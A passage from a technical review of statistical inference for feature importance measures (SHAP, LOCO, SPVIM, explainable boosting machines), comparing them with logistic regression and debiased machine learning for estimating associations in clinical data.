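Coverage is harder to prove for mean absolute SHAP because the derivative of |φ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The correction can therefore be badly wrong for people whose SHAP values are near zero. There may be many such people, since a covariate can be irrelevant for part of the population.

Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function

|φ| tanh(β|φ|)

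where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and β controls the smoothing. With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.3 counts as 0.299 and a value of 0.02 counts as 0.004. A larger β brings the function closer to the absolute value but makes the correction more sensitive to errors in φ̂.

β must therefore increase with the sample size, within limits. If the density of |φ(X)| is bounded near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) and slower than n^(1/2). The error in φ̂ must then shrink faster than n^(−3/8), and faster still if many SHAP values are close to zero. In Joseph's simulation, the errors of three common learners shrank at rates between n^(−0.25) and n^(−0.33). These were errors in the regression function, and the SHAP curve may be easier to learn, but the comparison shows how demanding the condition is.

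Mean squared SHAP avoids the kink. Taking the square root of both ends of its interval gives an interval for the root mean square, which is in the same units as the SHAP values and has the same coverage. (A negative lower limit becomes zero.)

To help φ̂ converge quickly, Whitehouse and colleagues also derive a way to learn the SHAP curve directly, with its own orthogonal correction. They test this learner in simulations but do not measure the coverage of the intervals. They simulated five correlated normal covariates with a non-linear regression function, used neural networks, and repeated each setting six times. As the sample grew from 500 to 20,000 cases, the mean squared error of the curve fell from 0.68 to 0.14 with the correction and full reuse of the data, and from 1.75 to 0.29 without the correction and with the data split in half.

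The square root of the corrected learner's error fell from 0.83 to 0.38. It would have fallen to 0.33 at a rate of n^(−1/4), and to 0.21 at n^(−3/8). Six repetitions are too few to establish the rate, but nothing in them suggests that the stricter condition held.

### Irrelevant and correlated covariates

If a covariate is irrelevant, φ, γ and α are zero for everyone. The estimate's leading error term and its estimated standard error both vanish. Their ratio no longer follows a normal distribution, so the usual argument for coverage fails.

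Whitehouse and colleagues fix this by keeping the variance estimate at or above a constant c. (Their formula takes the minimum of the estimate and c, but the method they describe requires the maximum.) In large samples, the interval for an irrelevant covariate then almost always contains zero, unlike bootstrap intervals for mean absolute SHAP. The interval for a weakly relevant covariate may be wider than necessary, and the theory does not determine the value of c.

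The theorem also requires the covariate combinations created by marginal SHAP to occur in the population, which rules out the example of pregnant men. The density ratios must also have a finite moment of order slightly above two, which limits how much they can vary. Two normally distributed covariates satisfy this condition only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. Many pairs of clinical or economic covariates are more strongly correlated than that, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

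### Conditional SHAP

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides intervals for the variance-based importance described earlier, which gives credit to a proxy that the model does not use. The estimand is

Ψⱼ = Σ w(S)[V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)], with V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S; X))²]

where v(S; X) is the expected prediction given the covariates in S. The estimator works as follows:

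1. Divide the cases into three folds. For each fold, use the other two to fit a copula, a model of how the covariates depend on each other.
2. Put the covariates in 30 random orders.
3. For each case and order, draw the unknown covariates 20 times from their estimated conditional distribution, and estimate the squared gap between the full prediction and the expected prediction.
4. Subtract the squared gap after covariate j enters from the gap before it enters, and average over the orders.
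5. Average over the cases, and divide the standard deviation across cases by √n to get the standard error.

In step 3, squaring the gap to an average of random draws would also count the noise in that average. In the paper's main simulation, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with independent standard normal covariates, and the importance of x₁ is 4. With 20 draws, squaring would add 4/20 = 0.2 to this, regardless of the number of cases. To avoid this, the estimator splits the draws into two groups of ten, computes a gap from each, and multiplies the two gaps.

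With 500 cases, coverage was between 0.91 and 0.96 for all five covariates, two of which were irrelevant. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 0.73 for x₁ and 0.68 for x₂. A separate run with larger samples made matters worse:

| Cases | Estimated standard error for x₁ | Actual standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 62% |
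| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 46% |

The paper attributes this to near-collinearity, which it says makes the error from estimating the copula too large to ignore. It recommends either grouping covariates with correlations of about 0.9 or more or using a bootstrap standard error.

The random orders may be a simpler explanation. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ reduces the squared gap by 8.41 if it enters before x₂, but by only 0.76 if it enters after. If all cases in a fold share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests, the three folds use 90 orders in total. Chance variation in how often x₁ comes first then adds a standard deviation of 3.825/√90, or 0.40. The standard error omits this variation, and adding more cases does not reduce it.

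Combining 0.40 with the estimated standard errors gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual standard deviations. If this explanation is right, using more orders would fix the problem, as would pairing each order with its reverse so that x₁ comes before x₂ exactly half the time. The paper varied the number of orders only with independent covariates, where the order makes no difference for a linear model.

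Assuming the wrong copula also reduces coverage. When x₁ and x₂ were most strongly related at low values but the estimator assumed a normal copula, coverage for the two was 0.80 and 0.88.

These intervals also differ from those of Whitehouse and colleagues because they describe the prediction function f rather than the regression function. The formulas do not include the outcome Y, and the simulations treat f as known. If f is the penalised regression with a slope of 0.8, the interval surrounds 0.64, the correct importance for that f. Interpreting the interval as an estimate for the regression function would reintroduce the first-order bias. The paper describes its result as a statement about how the model uses covariates.

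It applied the method to boosted trees predicting concrete strength and California house prices, and all eight covariates in each dataset were significant. This is weak evidence about individual covariates, because the interval for the unused proxy excluded zero in all 60 repetitions of the simulation that included one.

### Importance measured by predictive accuracy

Defining importance by predictive performance makes the orthogonal correction unnecessary. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines v(S) as the best predictive performance that any function of the covariates in S can achieve in the population, measured for example by variance explained, classification accuracy or AUROC. A covariate's Shapley value under v is its Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM).

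A small error in the prediction function has little effect on v(S) because the best function maximizes v(S), so the derivative there is zero. In the example with a true slope of 1, a fitted slope of 0.8 raises the mean squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. The covariate therefore reduces the squared error by 0.96 instead of 1, which matches the corrected SHAP estimate without needing a correction.

To estimate SPVIM, an analyst draws m subsets of covariates at random, trains a separate model on each, and measures its performance on held-out cases. A weighted regression like Kernel SHAP's then turns the performances into Shapley values. The variance of the estimate is approximately

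A/n + B/m

where A reflects the sampling of n cases and B the sampling of subsets. Drawing more subsets reduces only the second part, so m needs to grow only in proportion to n.

Williamson and Feng simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes. Each dataset had 200 covariates, of which three determined the outcome and four others were correlated with those three. With boosted trees, the coverage of their 95% intervals rose to the nominal level as the sample grew from 500 to 4,000 cases. Their estimates also matched the true SPVIM ranking better than mean absolute SHAP did, though mean absolute SHAP is not designed to estimate SPVIM.

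They also predicted deaths in intensive care from 37 covariates, using boosted trees and then neural networks. The two models' SPVIM rankings of the covariates had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 (1 means identical rankings), compared with 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP and 0.39 for LIME. The SPVIM intervals were wide, however.

Williamson and Feng report that they needed models for only 119 distinct subsets, which is hard to reconcile with their sampling rule. The rule requires at least as many draws as cases, and 4,000 draws from their distribution would include well over 1,000 distinct subsets of 37 covariates. The method may therefore require fitting many more models than their example suggests.

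### Leaving one covariate out

A simpler measure compares the full model with a model that leaves out covariate j. It is known as LOCO, for "leave out covariates" or "leave one covariate out". Writing μ₋ⱼ for the regression function without covariate j, LOCO has two equivalent forms:

LOCOⱼ = E[(μ₀(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ₀(X))²]

For a yes/no outcome, LOCO is zero exactly when the covariate has no conditional association with the outcome. It is 0.25 for each coin in the exclusive-or example and zero for a pure proxy.

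LOCO is the increase in prediction error when we drop a covariate. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values are more complicated than LOCO, take more computation, and add little to it. With squared error, a covariate's Shapley value is a weighted average of its LOCO values over all possible submodels. They question why importance in these submodels matters, since most of them predict badly. They also say that a Shapley value of 7.2, for example, has no interpretation like LOCO's.

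They also reject the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated covariates. If d covariates are identical copies and only the first has a coefficient, β, then its LOCO is zero and its Shapley value is β²/d, which is small when d is large. If instead the other d − 1 covariates have coefficient γ and the first has none, it still gets a positive Shapley value. (They give this as γ²d², but the shares must add up to the explained variance, so it is γ²(d − 1)²/d.)

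In these cases LOCO is zero for every covariate. This is correct as a measure of conditional association, but it could lead a reader to discard a whole group of informative covariates. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest also calculating LOCO for groups of correlated covariates. Their preferred version divides LOCO by the part of the covariate's variance that the other covariates cannot predict. In a linear model this equals the squared coefficient, βⱼ².

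An analyst can form a LOCO interval by cross-fitting: training both models on part of the data, comparing them on the rest, and rotating the parts. Another method, HulC, divides the data into six blocks, computes LOCO in each, and uses the smallest and largest estimates as the ends of the interval. The interval misses the true value only when all six estimates fall on the same side of it, which happens 3.1% of the time if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

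The two forms of LOCO can give different values once fitted models replace the true functions. In the example with a slope of 0.8, the squared difference in predictions gives 0.64, while the difference in prediction errors gives 0.96. The squared difference in predictions has first-order bias, so the difference in prediction errors is the safer choice. Verdinelli and Wasserman say that LOCO has no first-order bias, but their step-by-step procedure uses the squared difference in predictions.

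LOCO and SPVIM have the same difficulty near zero as mean squared SHAP. The error of a LOCO estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the true value is far from zero, but like n^(−1) when it is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that has the right width in both situations and correct coverage in between. The existing remedies all widen the interval by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Williamson and Feng do so for their SPVIM test by estimating two non-zero quantities on separate data and comparing them. Verdinelli and Wasserman add s/√n at each end, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome.

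The added margin can be larger than the LOCO value itself. In the example with log-odds −1 + 2x₁ + x₂, the LOCO of x₂ is 0.0095, although its adjusted odds ratio is 2.72. With 1,000 cases, the added margin is 0.0155, so an interval centred on the true value would include zero even without sampling error. A correctly specified logistic regression on the same data would estimate the log odds ratio of 1 with a standard error of about 0.15.

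The four estimands have different meanings at zero, which matters for anyone using the intervals as tests:

| Estimand | Describes | Zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared or absolute marginal SHAP | the regression function | no conditional association, if all combinations can occur |
| Conditional Shapley importance | a given prediction function | the covariate never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known |
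| SPVIM | the best predictor for every subset | the covariate adds no accuracy to any subset |
| LOCO | the best predictors with and without the covariate | no conditional association, for a yes/no outcome |

### What software offers

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package for global importance measures based on prediction error. The package offers confidence intervals or tests for several of these measures, but not for SAGE, the relative of SHAP that divides predictive accuracy among covariates. Covert, Lundberg and Lee constructed intervals for SAGE from the variation across sampled orderings of the covariates, but Burk and colleagues leave them out because the intervals' coverage is unclear. They name another R package, vimp, as a source of population-level intervals for LOCO and SPVIM.

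Even a valid test may not test the kind of importance the reader has in mind. Burk and colleagues distinguish between a covariate's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and in the data-generating process. In one of their examples, the outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, x₂ is correlated with x₁, and x₄ is irrelevant. They trained random forests with and without each covariate and tested the difference in prediction error on held-out cases. The p-value for the irrelevant covariate, x₄, was 2 × 10⁻³³ after correction for multiple testing.

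The forest without x₄ predicted slightly worse, so the test's result was correct for those two forests. This is probably because the software, by default, tries two randomly chosen covariates at each split when there are four but only one when there are three. Removing any covariate then changes the learner as well as its inputs. The printed interval for x₁, from 1.05 to 1.29, doesn't contain its importance score of 0.75, so the interval and the score must summarise the differences in error differently.

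Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) link SHAP values to p-values in *SHAP-XRT*, which turns each gain in the Shapley sum into a hypothesis test for a single case. The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether or not covariate j is added to the known covariates, when the software draws the rest at random. For outputs between 0 and 1, they prove an upper limit on the test's expected p-value, which with many random draws is one minus the gain. A gain of 0.9 therefore implies an expected p-value of at most 0.1, but a gain of 0.1 implies almost nothing. As with the φ-table, a small p-value is evidence only about the model.

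### Signs, odds ratios and single cases

None of the intervals for global importance shows whether an association is positive or negative. If we recode a yes/no covariate by swapping 0 and 1, an odds ratio of 7.39 becomes 0.14, but the importance measures stay the same. We also can't convert the intervals into odds ratios. With a yes/no outcome, the intervals by Whitehouse and colleagues apply to SHAP on the probability scale.

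Whitehouse and colleagues expect their method to extend to other smooth summaries of the SHAP curve, though they don't prove it. It might therefore work for a signed measure such as the slope of the SHAP values against the covariate, which has no kink. Because the slope is linear in φ, the estimated curve φ̂ cancels out of the score, and only the model and the multipliers remain. The slope would be an average difference in probability per unit of the covariate.

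The intervals are also computed for a fixed set of covariates and don't account for measurement error or for differences between the sample and the population of interest. The theorems apply only if the learner converges fast enough, which cannot be confirmed from data. Testing many covariates also requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

The theory is much less developed for an individual's SHAP value. Williamson and Feng consider valid inference at this level "difficult, if not impossible". But *Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2024) constructs intervals for the SHAP curve at a chosen point, using kernel smoothing, which averages over nearby cases. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, this method converges more slowly than n^(−1/2), assumes a smooth curve, and needs either a separate regression for every subset of covariates or knowledge of the covariates' conditional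 densities.

Slow convergence is expected because only cases similar to the individual are informative. With five covariates, the error of standard kernel regression shrinks like n^(−2/9), so halving it takes about 23 times as much data. Morzywolek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2025) avoid this slow rate by estimating the closest approximation to the SHAP curve within a restricted class of smooth functions. Whitehouse and colleagues caution that this approximation may be far from the true curve.

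## Would an interpretable model estimate associations better?

Most intervals with proven coverage are for unsigned importance scores, which can't be converted into odds ratios. The alternative is to skip the explanation step and fit a model whose own terms describe the association, such as a logistic regression. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this, although its subject is decisions about people rather than scientific inference.

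### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box is a second model. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be an interpretable version of the same model and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users usually can't tell where.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions well while using different covariates.

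The argument fits LIME better than SHAP, because LIME's surrogate is a second model. A SHAP value is an average of the original model's outputs, and the software can sometimes compute it exactly. But it is only a summary, and very different models can have the same SHAP values. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system's output. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc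 Explainability* (2024) recommends validating post hoc methods and setting limits on their use, as scientists do with expert judgement. These are good arguments for using explanations when working with a model, but they don't establish whether its attributions describe associations in the population.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation can't establish how a phenomenon is structured, because accuracy only compares predicted outcomes with observed ones and faithfulness only concerns the model. Together, accuracy and faithfulness can at most suggest hypotheses to test with outside evidence.

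Oh and Jin, however, use "structure" to mean causes and mechanisms, and they explicitly exclude predictive regularities. An association is a predictive regularity. If the model equals the regression function, its outputs determine every conditional association among the covariates it includes. Their argument therefore rules out causal readings of SHAP and, for the same reason, of a logistic regression coefficient.

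### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tables of meaningful covariates, though many analysts choose a black box because they expect it to predict better. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also expects a large enough set of nearly equally accurate models to include a simple one.

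*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten classifiers for identifying people who reported a past heart attack, using data on 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. One classifier was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each covariate, plus terms for some pairs. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a past heart attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one.

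The EBM had an AUROC of 0.8430 and logistic regression had 0.8405, while the full set of models ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. These models excluded two covariates that are often consequences of heart disease: a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest CT scan. Dropping them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

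Three clinical studies from 2026 show that the loss in predictive performance from using an interpretable model varies. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* found a small but statistically significant loss for an EBM and a large one for logistic regression. In *Optimizing cardiovascular disease diagnosis through machine learning models integrating oxidized low-density lipoprotein*, XGBoost significantly outperformed logistic regression. *Predicting Complicated Appendicitis* had only 28 complicated cases in its test set, too few to determine whether performance differed, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.021 to 0.095.

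| Outcome | Interpretable model | Black box | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack | EBM | TabICL, a pretrained model for tables | 0.001 |
| Past heart attack | logistic regression | TabICL | 0.004 |
| Admission to hospital | EBM | gradient boosting | 0.004 |
| Admission to hospital | logistic regression | gradient boosting | 0.079 |
| Cardiovascular disease | logistic regression | XGBoost | 0.018 |
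| Complicated appendicitis | penalised logistic regression | CatBoost | 0.037 |

A small loss of accuracy does not show that a model has the associations right. In the survey, removing prior stroke lowered the AUROC by only about 0.008, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues consider it the strongest remaining indicator of other disease. If removing such a covariate lowers the AUROC so little, a model could misrepresent a weaker association with almost no loss of accuracy.

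### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates adjusted odds ratios, assuming that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the terms the analyst chose. Its 95% confidence intervals account for variation between samples of people. In large samples, about 95% of these intervals contain the true odds ratio if the assumed form is correct, the observations are independent, the model is fitted without a penalty, and the analyst chose the terms before looking at the outcomes.

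If the form is wrong, the coefficients converge to those of the logistic model that best approximates the true probabilities. Take the earlier example of an interaction between two independent fair coins:

log-odds = −1 + 2x₁x₂

A regression without the product term gives a single odds ratio for x₁, which approaches 2.90 as the sample grows. The true odds ratio is 7.39 for people with x₂ = 1 and 1 for people with x₂ = 0. With 10,000 cases, a typical 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 3.2 and contains neither true value. Robust standard errors don't help, because they only make the interval valid for 2.90.

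Marginal SHAP gives 4.48 and 1.65 for the same example. These are also wrong, but they do show that the association differs between the two groups. A regression with the product term would estimate both odds ratios correctly.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weighted covariate with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

*Pre-Deployment Audit of Actionability and Equity in Severe Tooth Loss Prediction* uses an EBM of this form. The estimand is the curve fⱼ, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a straight line. The difference fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a) is the log adjusted odds ratio comparing someone with xⱼ = b to someone with xⱼ = a.

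Marginal SHAP on the log-odds scale would only reproduce these curves. In a study of deaths in intensive care, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* plots the terms of the logistic regression and the EBM directly, but needs SHAP values to draw the corresponding plots for XGBoost.

An EBM builds its curves from many small trees, each of which uses a single covariate. The usual error bars come from refitting the model to resampled data, which Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, describe as only heuristically justified. They derive confidence intervals by changing how the trees combine. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the total, while their version takes a running average:

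f after b trees = ((b − 1)/b) × (f after b − 1 trees) + (λ/b) × (new tree)

where λ is the learning rate. As the number of trees grows, the curve at each point approaches a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, with weights that the software can calculate. Its standard error is then the noise in the outcome, σ, times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Averaging shrinks the curve to λ/(1 + λ) of its size, which is one half when λ = 1. Unlike the bias of most penalised models, this shrinkage has a known size, so Fang and colleagues reverse it by multiplying the curve by (1 + λ)/λ. The standard error falls in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

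The theory assumes that the true function is additive and its curves have no jumps, that the covariates are continuous, and that the choice of splits is independent of the values in the leaves. The outcome must also be continuous, with the same error variance for everyone. A yes/no outcome violates the equal-variance condition, because its variance is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but about 0.05 when the probability is 0.05. The guarantee therefore does not yet extend to classifiers, where analysts still rely on refitting.

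### Debiased machine learning for one coefficient

Often a researcher cares about one covariate, D, and includes the others, Z, only for adjustment. Debiased machine learning estimates a coefficient for D without assuming a form for Z:

1. Train a flexible model to predict the outcome Y from Z. Call its predictions l̂(Z).
2. Train another to predict D from Z. Call its predictions m̂(Z).
3. On cases held out from both, regress Y − l̂(Z) on D − m̂(Z).

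The slope is the estimate:

θ̂ = Σ [D − m̂(Z)] [Y − l̂(Z)] / Σ [D − m̂(Z)]²

With a yes/no outcome, θ is the difference in the probability of a yes associated with one more unit of D, given Z. (Versions for the log-odds also exist.) Like the orthogonal correction to SHAP, the method works because the bias depends on products of the two models' errors.

For example, suppose D = 0.5Z + noise and Y = D + Z + noise, where Z and both noise terms have variance 1. The true coefficient on D is 1. If both models shrink their predictions by 20%, the debiased estimate approaches 1.02. If the analyst instead fits the outcome with a coefficient for Z that is 20% too small, subtracts that part, and regresses the remainder on D, the estimate approaches 1.08. Halving the shrinkage reduces the first bias from 0.02 to about 0.005, but the second only from 0.08 to 0.04.

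The interval covers sampling variation, including the effect of estimating the two models if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). D must also vary among people with the same Z. If D and Z have a correlation of 0.99, Z predicts 98% of D's variance and the standard error is about seven times as large as it would be without the correlation. The larger standard error is correct because the data contain little information about D separately from Z.

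If the difference in probability varies between people, θ is a weighted average that gives more weight to groups in which D varies more. In the example with log-odds −1 + 2x₁ + x₂, x₁ raises the probability by 0.46 when x₂ = 0 and by 0.38 when x₂ = 1. If the two groups are equally large, and x₁ is present in half of the group with x₂ = 0 and a tenth of the group with x₂ = 1, θ is 0.44 instead of the simple average of 0.42. For the exclusive-or of two coins, the differences are 1 and −1 and θ is zero, so a coefficient of zero does not rule out a conditional association.

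| Method | Estimand | Main assumption | Error bars cover | Error bars leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adjusted odds ratio | the chosen terms are correct | sampling of people | wrong form, selection of terms |
| EBM with the new intervals | a curve for each covariate | additive truth, continuous outcome | sampling of people | interactions missing from the model |
| Debiased coefficient | average adjusted difference in probability | both models learn fast enough, and D varies given Z | sampling of people and error in both models | variation in the association between people |

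None of these intervals allows for covariates that the researcher did not measure.

### Explaining a model whose terms are known

An EBM can also be used to test SHAP and LIME, because its terms show how important each covariate is to its predictions. Bin Tareaf and colleagues ran both methods on their EBM and compared the resulting covariate rankings with the exact ranking from the EBM's terms. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when as many pairs of covariates are in the wrong order as in the right one.

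| Explainer | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, at best | about 0.63 | 81% |

LIME did not improve with more samples. Its ten strongest covariates included about six of the true ten, a Jaccard index of 0.45 (shared covariates divided by distinct covariates across both lists).

LIME's failure to converge fits the earlier analysis of its estimand. Its coefficients compare the case's bin with the other bins, whereas the EBM's importances measure the size of each term's contribution. More samples make LIME's coefficients more precise, but they still measure a different quantity. KernelSHAP may not reach 1 either, because it splits each pairwise term between two covariates.

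This test compares explainers with the EBM rather than with the true associations in the population, so an explainer with a τ of 1 would reproduce any errors in the EBM's curves. Bin Tareaf and colleagues refitted the EBM to the following year's survey and got similar results within the uncertainty bands. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the shape of the curves, although a bias could recur in both years.

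The researchers also trained most of the models with class weights, so that the 5.7% of respondents with a heart attack counted as much in total as the other 94.3%. This multiplies the predicted odds by about 17, so a person with a true risk of 5.7% gets a prediction near 50%. If the model's form is correct, the weights don't change odds ratios or SHAP values on the log-odds scale. But they do change SHAP values on the probability scale, which no longer describe differences in real risk.

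### What a single attribution can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model behaves near the case being explained, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. The paper considers methods that, like SHAP, satisfy the efficiency condition and, in an additive model, base each covariate's attribution only on that covariate's curve.

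They prove that if the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including piecewise linear ones, no test based on such an attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. With one covariate, for example, the SHAP value is f(x) minus the average of f. Raising or lowering the model's predictions elsewhere changes that average, so the SHAP value can be made any number while the model stays the same around the case. A rising curve and a falling curve can therefore receive the same SHAP value.

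Attributions can mislead for simple models too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ in the background is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. The result also requires the background mean of x to be near zero. If every background value is 0.9 and n = 2, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time.

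In experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets, SHAP was little better than guessing at predicting whether a small increase in a covariate would raise the output. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by querying the model directly at many nearby points.

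The theorem is a strong objection to inferring the direction of an association from the sign of one person's SHAP value. It is a weaker objection to inferring it from a plot of many people's values, because the average prediction cancels when one compares two people. The plot can still average away part of an interaction.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use learning theory to define when an explanation is informative. Suppose someone knows the class of functions a model belongs to and the model's prediction for one case. An explanation is informative if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set of models still possible. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

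By this definition, a SHAP explanation is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Marginal SHAP depends only on the overall average and on the model's outputs at points that share at least one covariate value with the case. A deep enough tree can use tiny leaves to match those values and still fit any labels elsewhere. A known limit on depth also limits the number of leaves, so SHAP becomes informative given enough points.

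SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers the curves of an additive model exactly. One explanation gives only one point on each curve, and one point doesn't constrain a curve that can jump anywhere. SHAP values for thousands of people trace out much more of each curve, so the result of Günther and colleagues limits what an individual can learn from a single explanation more than what a researcher can learn from a whole dataset.

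### When explainers disagree

Papers from 2026 report very different levels of agreement between explainers. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.11. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, the correlation between SHAP and LIME was 0.83 for a random forest but 0.24 for a single decision tree. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared one to four of their top five covariates, depending on the model and disease stage.

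Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The eye-movement study compared LIME explanations of selected, correctly classified cases with SHAP rankings for the whole dataset. Even perfect calculations can disagree when one describes a few cases and the other describes an average over the dataset. Low agreement therefore does not show that either method is wrong.

SHAP and LIME obtain all their information about the disease by querying the same classifier, so they would agree about a strong pattern even if the classifier had learned it by mistake. The hepatitis study regards their agreement on one blood marker as informative because the methods work so differently, but that difference does not rule out such a mistake.

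Agreement between models is a separate matter, and it can be high. In *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, the SHAP rankings from XGBoost and CatBoost had a correlation of 0.98. But both models are boosted trees and may share biases.

An interpretable model needs no explainer, so two people who read the same logistic regression get the same odds ratio. They can still rank the covariates differently, depending on whether they account for how common each covariate is.

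### Where interpretable models go wrong

Some interpretable models are designed to be short, which makes them poor evidence about the covariates they omit. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that finds short lists of if-then rules. One list with three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a rule must correct at least 1% of all predictions to be included. A rule based only on an exposure that fewer than 1% of people have cannot meet this threshold, however strongly the exposure is associated with the outcome.

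Scoring systems have a similar limitation. Rudin's example adds or subtracts whole points for age and past arrests, and each point changes the log-odds by 1. Every item that adds one point therefore has an estimated odds ratio of 2.72, even if the true odds ratios are 2 for one item and 3.5 for another. The points are convenient for prediction, but an unpenalised regression is better for estimating odds ratios.

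The shrinkage from ordinary penalties is less visible. A printed ridge or lasso regression looks just like an unpenalised one, but the usual standard errors don't apply.

Using the same outcomes to choose the covariates and to fit the regression is another source of error. Suppose an analyst tests 20 independent, irrelevant covariates and reports the one with the smallest p-value. That p-value will be below 0.05 in 64% of samples. The final regression may contain only that covariate and look as if it had been planned. As with screening by SHAP, the remedy is to run the regression on data that were not used to choose the covariates.

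Correlated covariates are difficult for every method. An unpenalised regression at least produces wide intervals, but an EBM may split the association between two nearly identical covariates in a way that depends on its training. Even a correct linear model gives a large weight to a suppressor, so an interpretable coefficient can still mislead someone who wants an unconditional association.

Rudin's argument about many equally good models also has a drawback for inference. If a set of such models contains one that is simple and accurate, it may contain several that use different covariates. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the one they find most interpretable. That is reasonable for a decision tool, but when estimating associations, we have no reason to believe one model's coefficients over another's just because the model is easier to read.

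### What a simple model can miss

In the hospital admissions study, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.817 for the EBM and 0.821 for gradient boosting. The EBM achieved nearly all of the improvement over a straight-line model by using curves and perhaps pairwise terms, without a black box. Rudin similarly argues that if "hidden patterns" help a black box to predict, a transparent model might find them too if its form is flexible enough.

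An interpretable model's form is sometimes not flexible enough to capture an association. Suppose an outcome occurs when an odd number of three fair coins show 1. No single coin or pair of coins gives any information about the outcome, so even an additive model with every pairwise term predicts a probability of one half for every case. A perfect flexible model predicts every case correctly, and SHAP gives each coin a value of +0.17 or −0.17. These values show that the coins matter, but not that they matter only in combination. In practice, a tree-based classifier could also miss this pattern, because no first split improves its predictions.

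More commonly, the analyst has left an interaction or a nonlinear effect out of a regression that could have included it. If a flexible model predicts held-out cases clearly better than the regression, the regression is missing something, and a SHAP plot can suggest what. In the example with log-odds −1 + 2x₁x₂, colouring the dots for x₁ by the value of x₂ would reveal the interaction.

The analyst can then add the product term and fit the regression to new cases. With 1,000 new cases, a typical 95% interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios is about 4 to 13, and the true value is 7.39. The interval is valid because the analyst did not use these cases to find the term.
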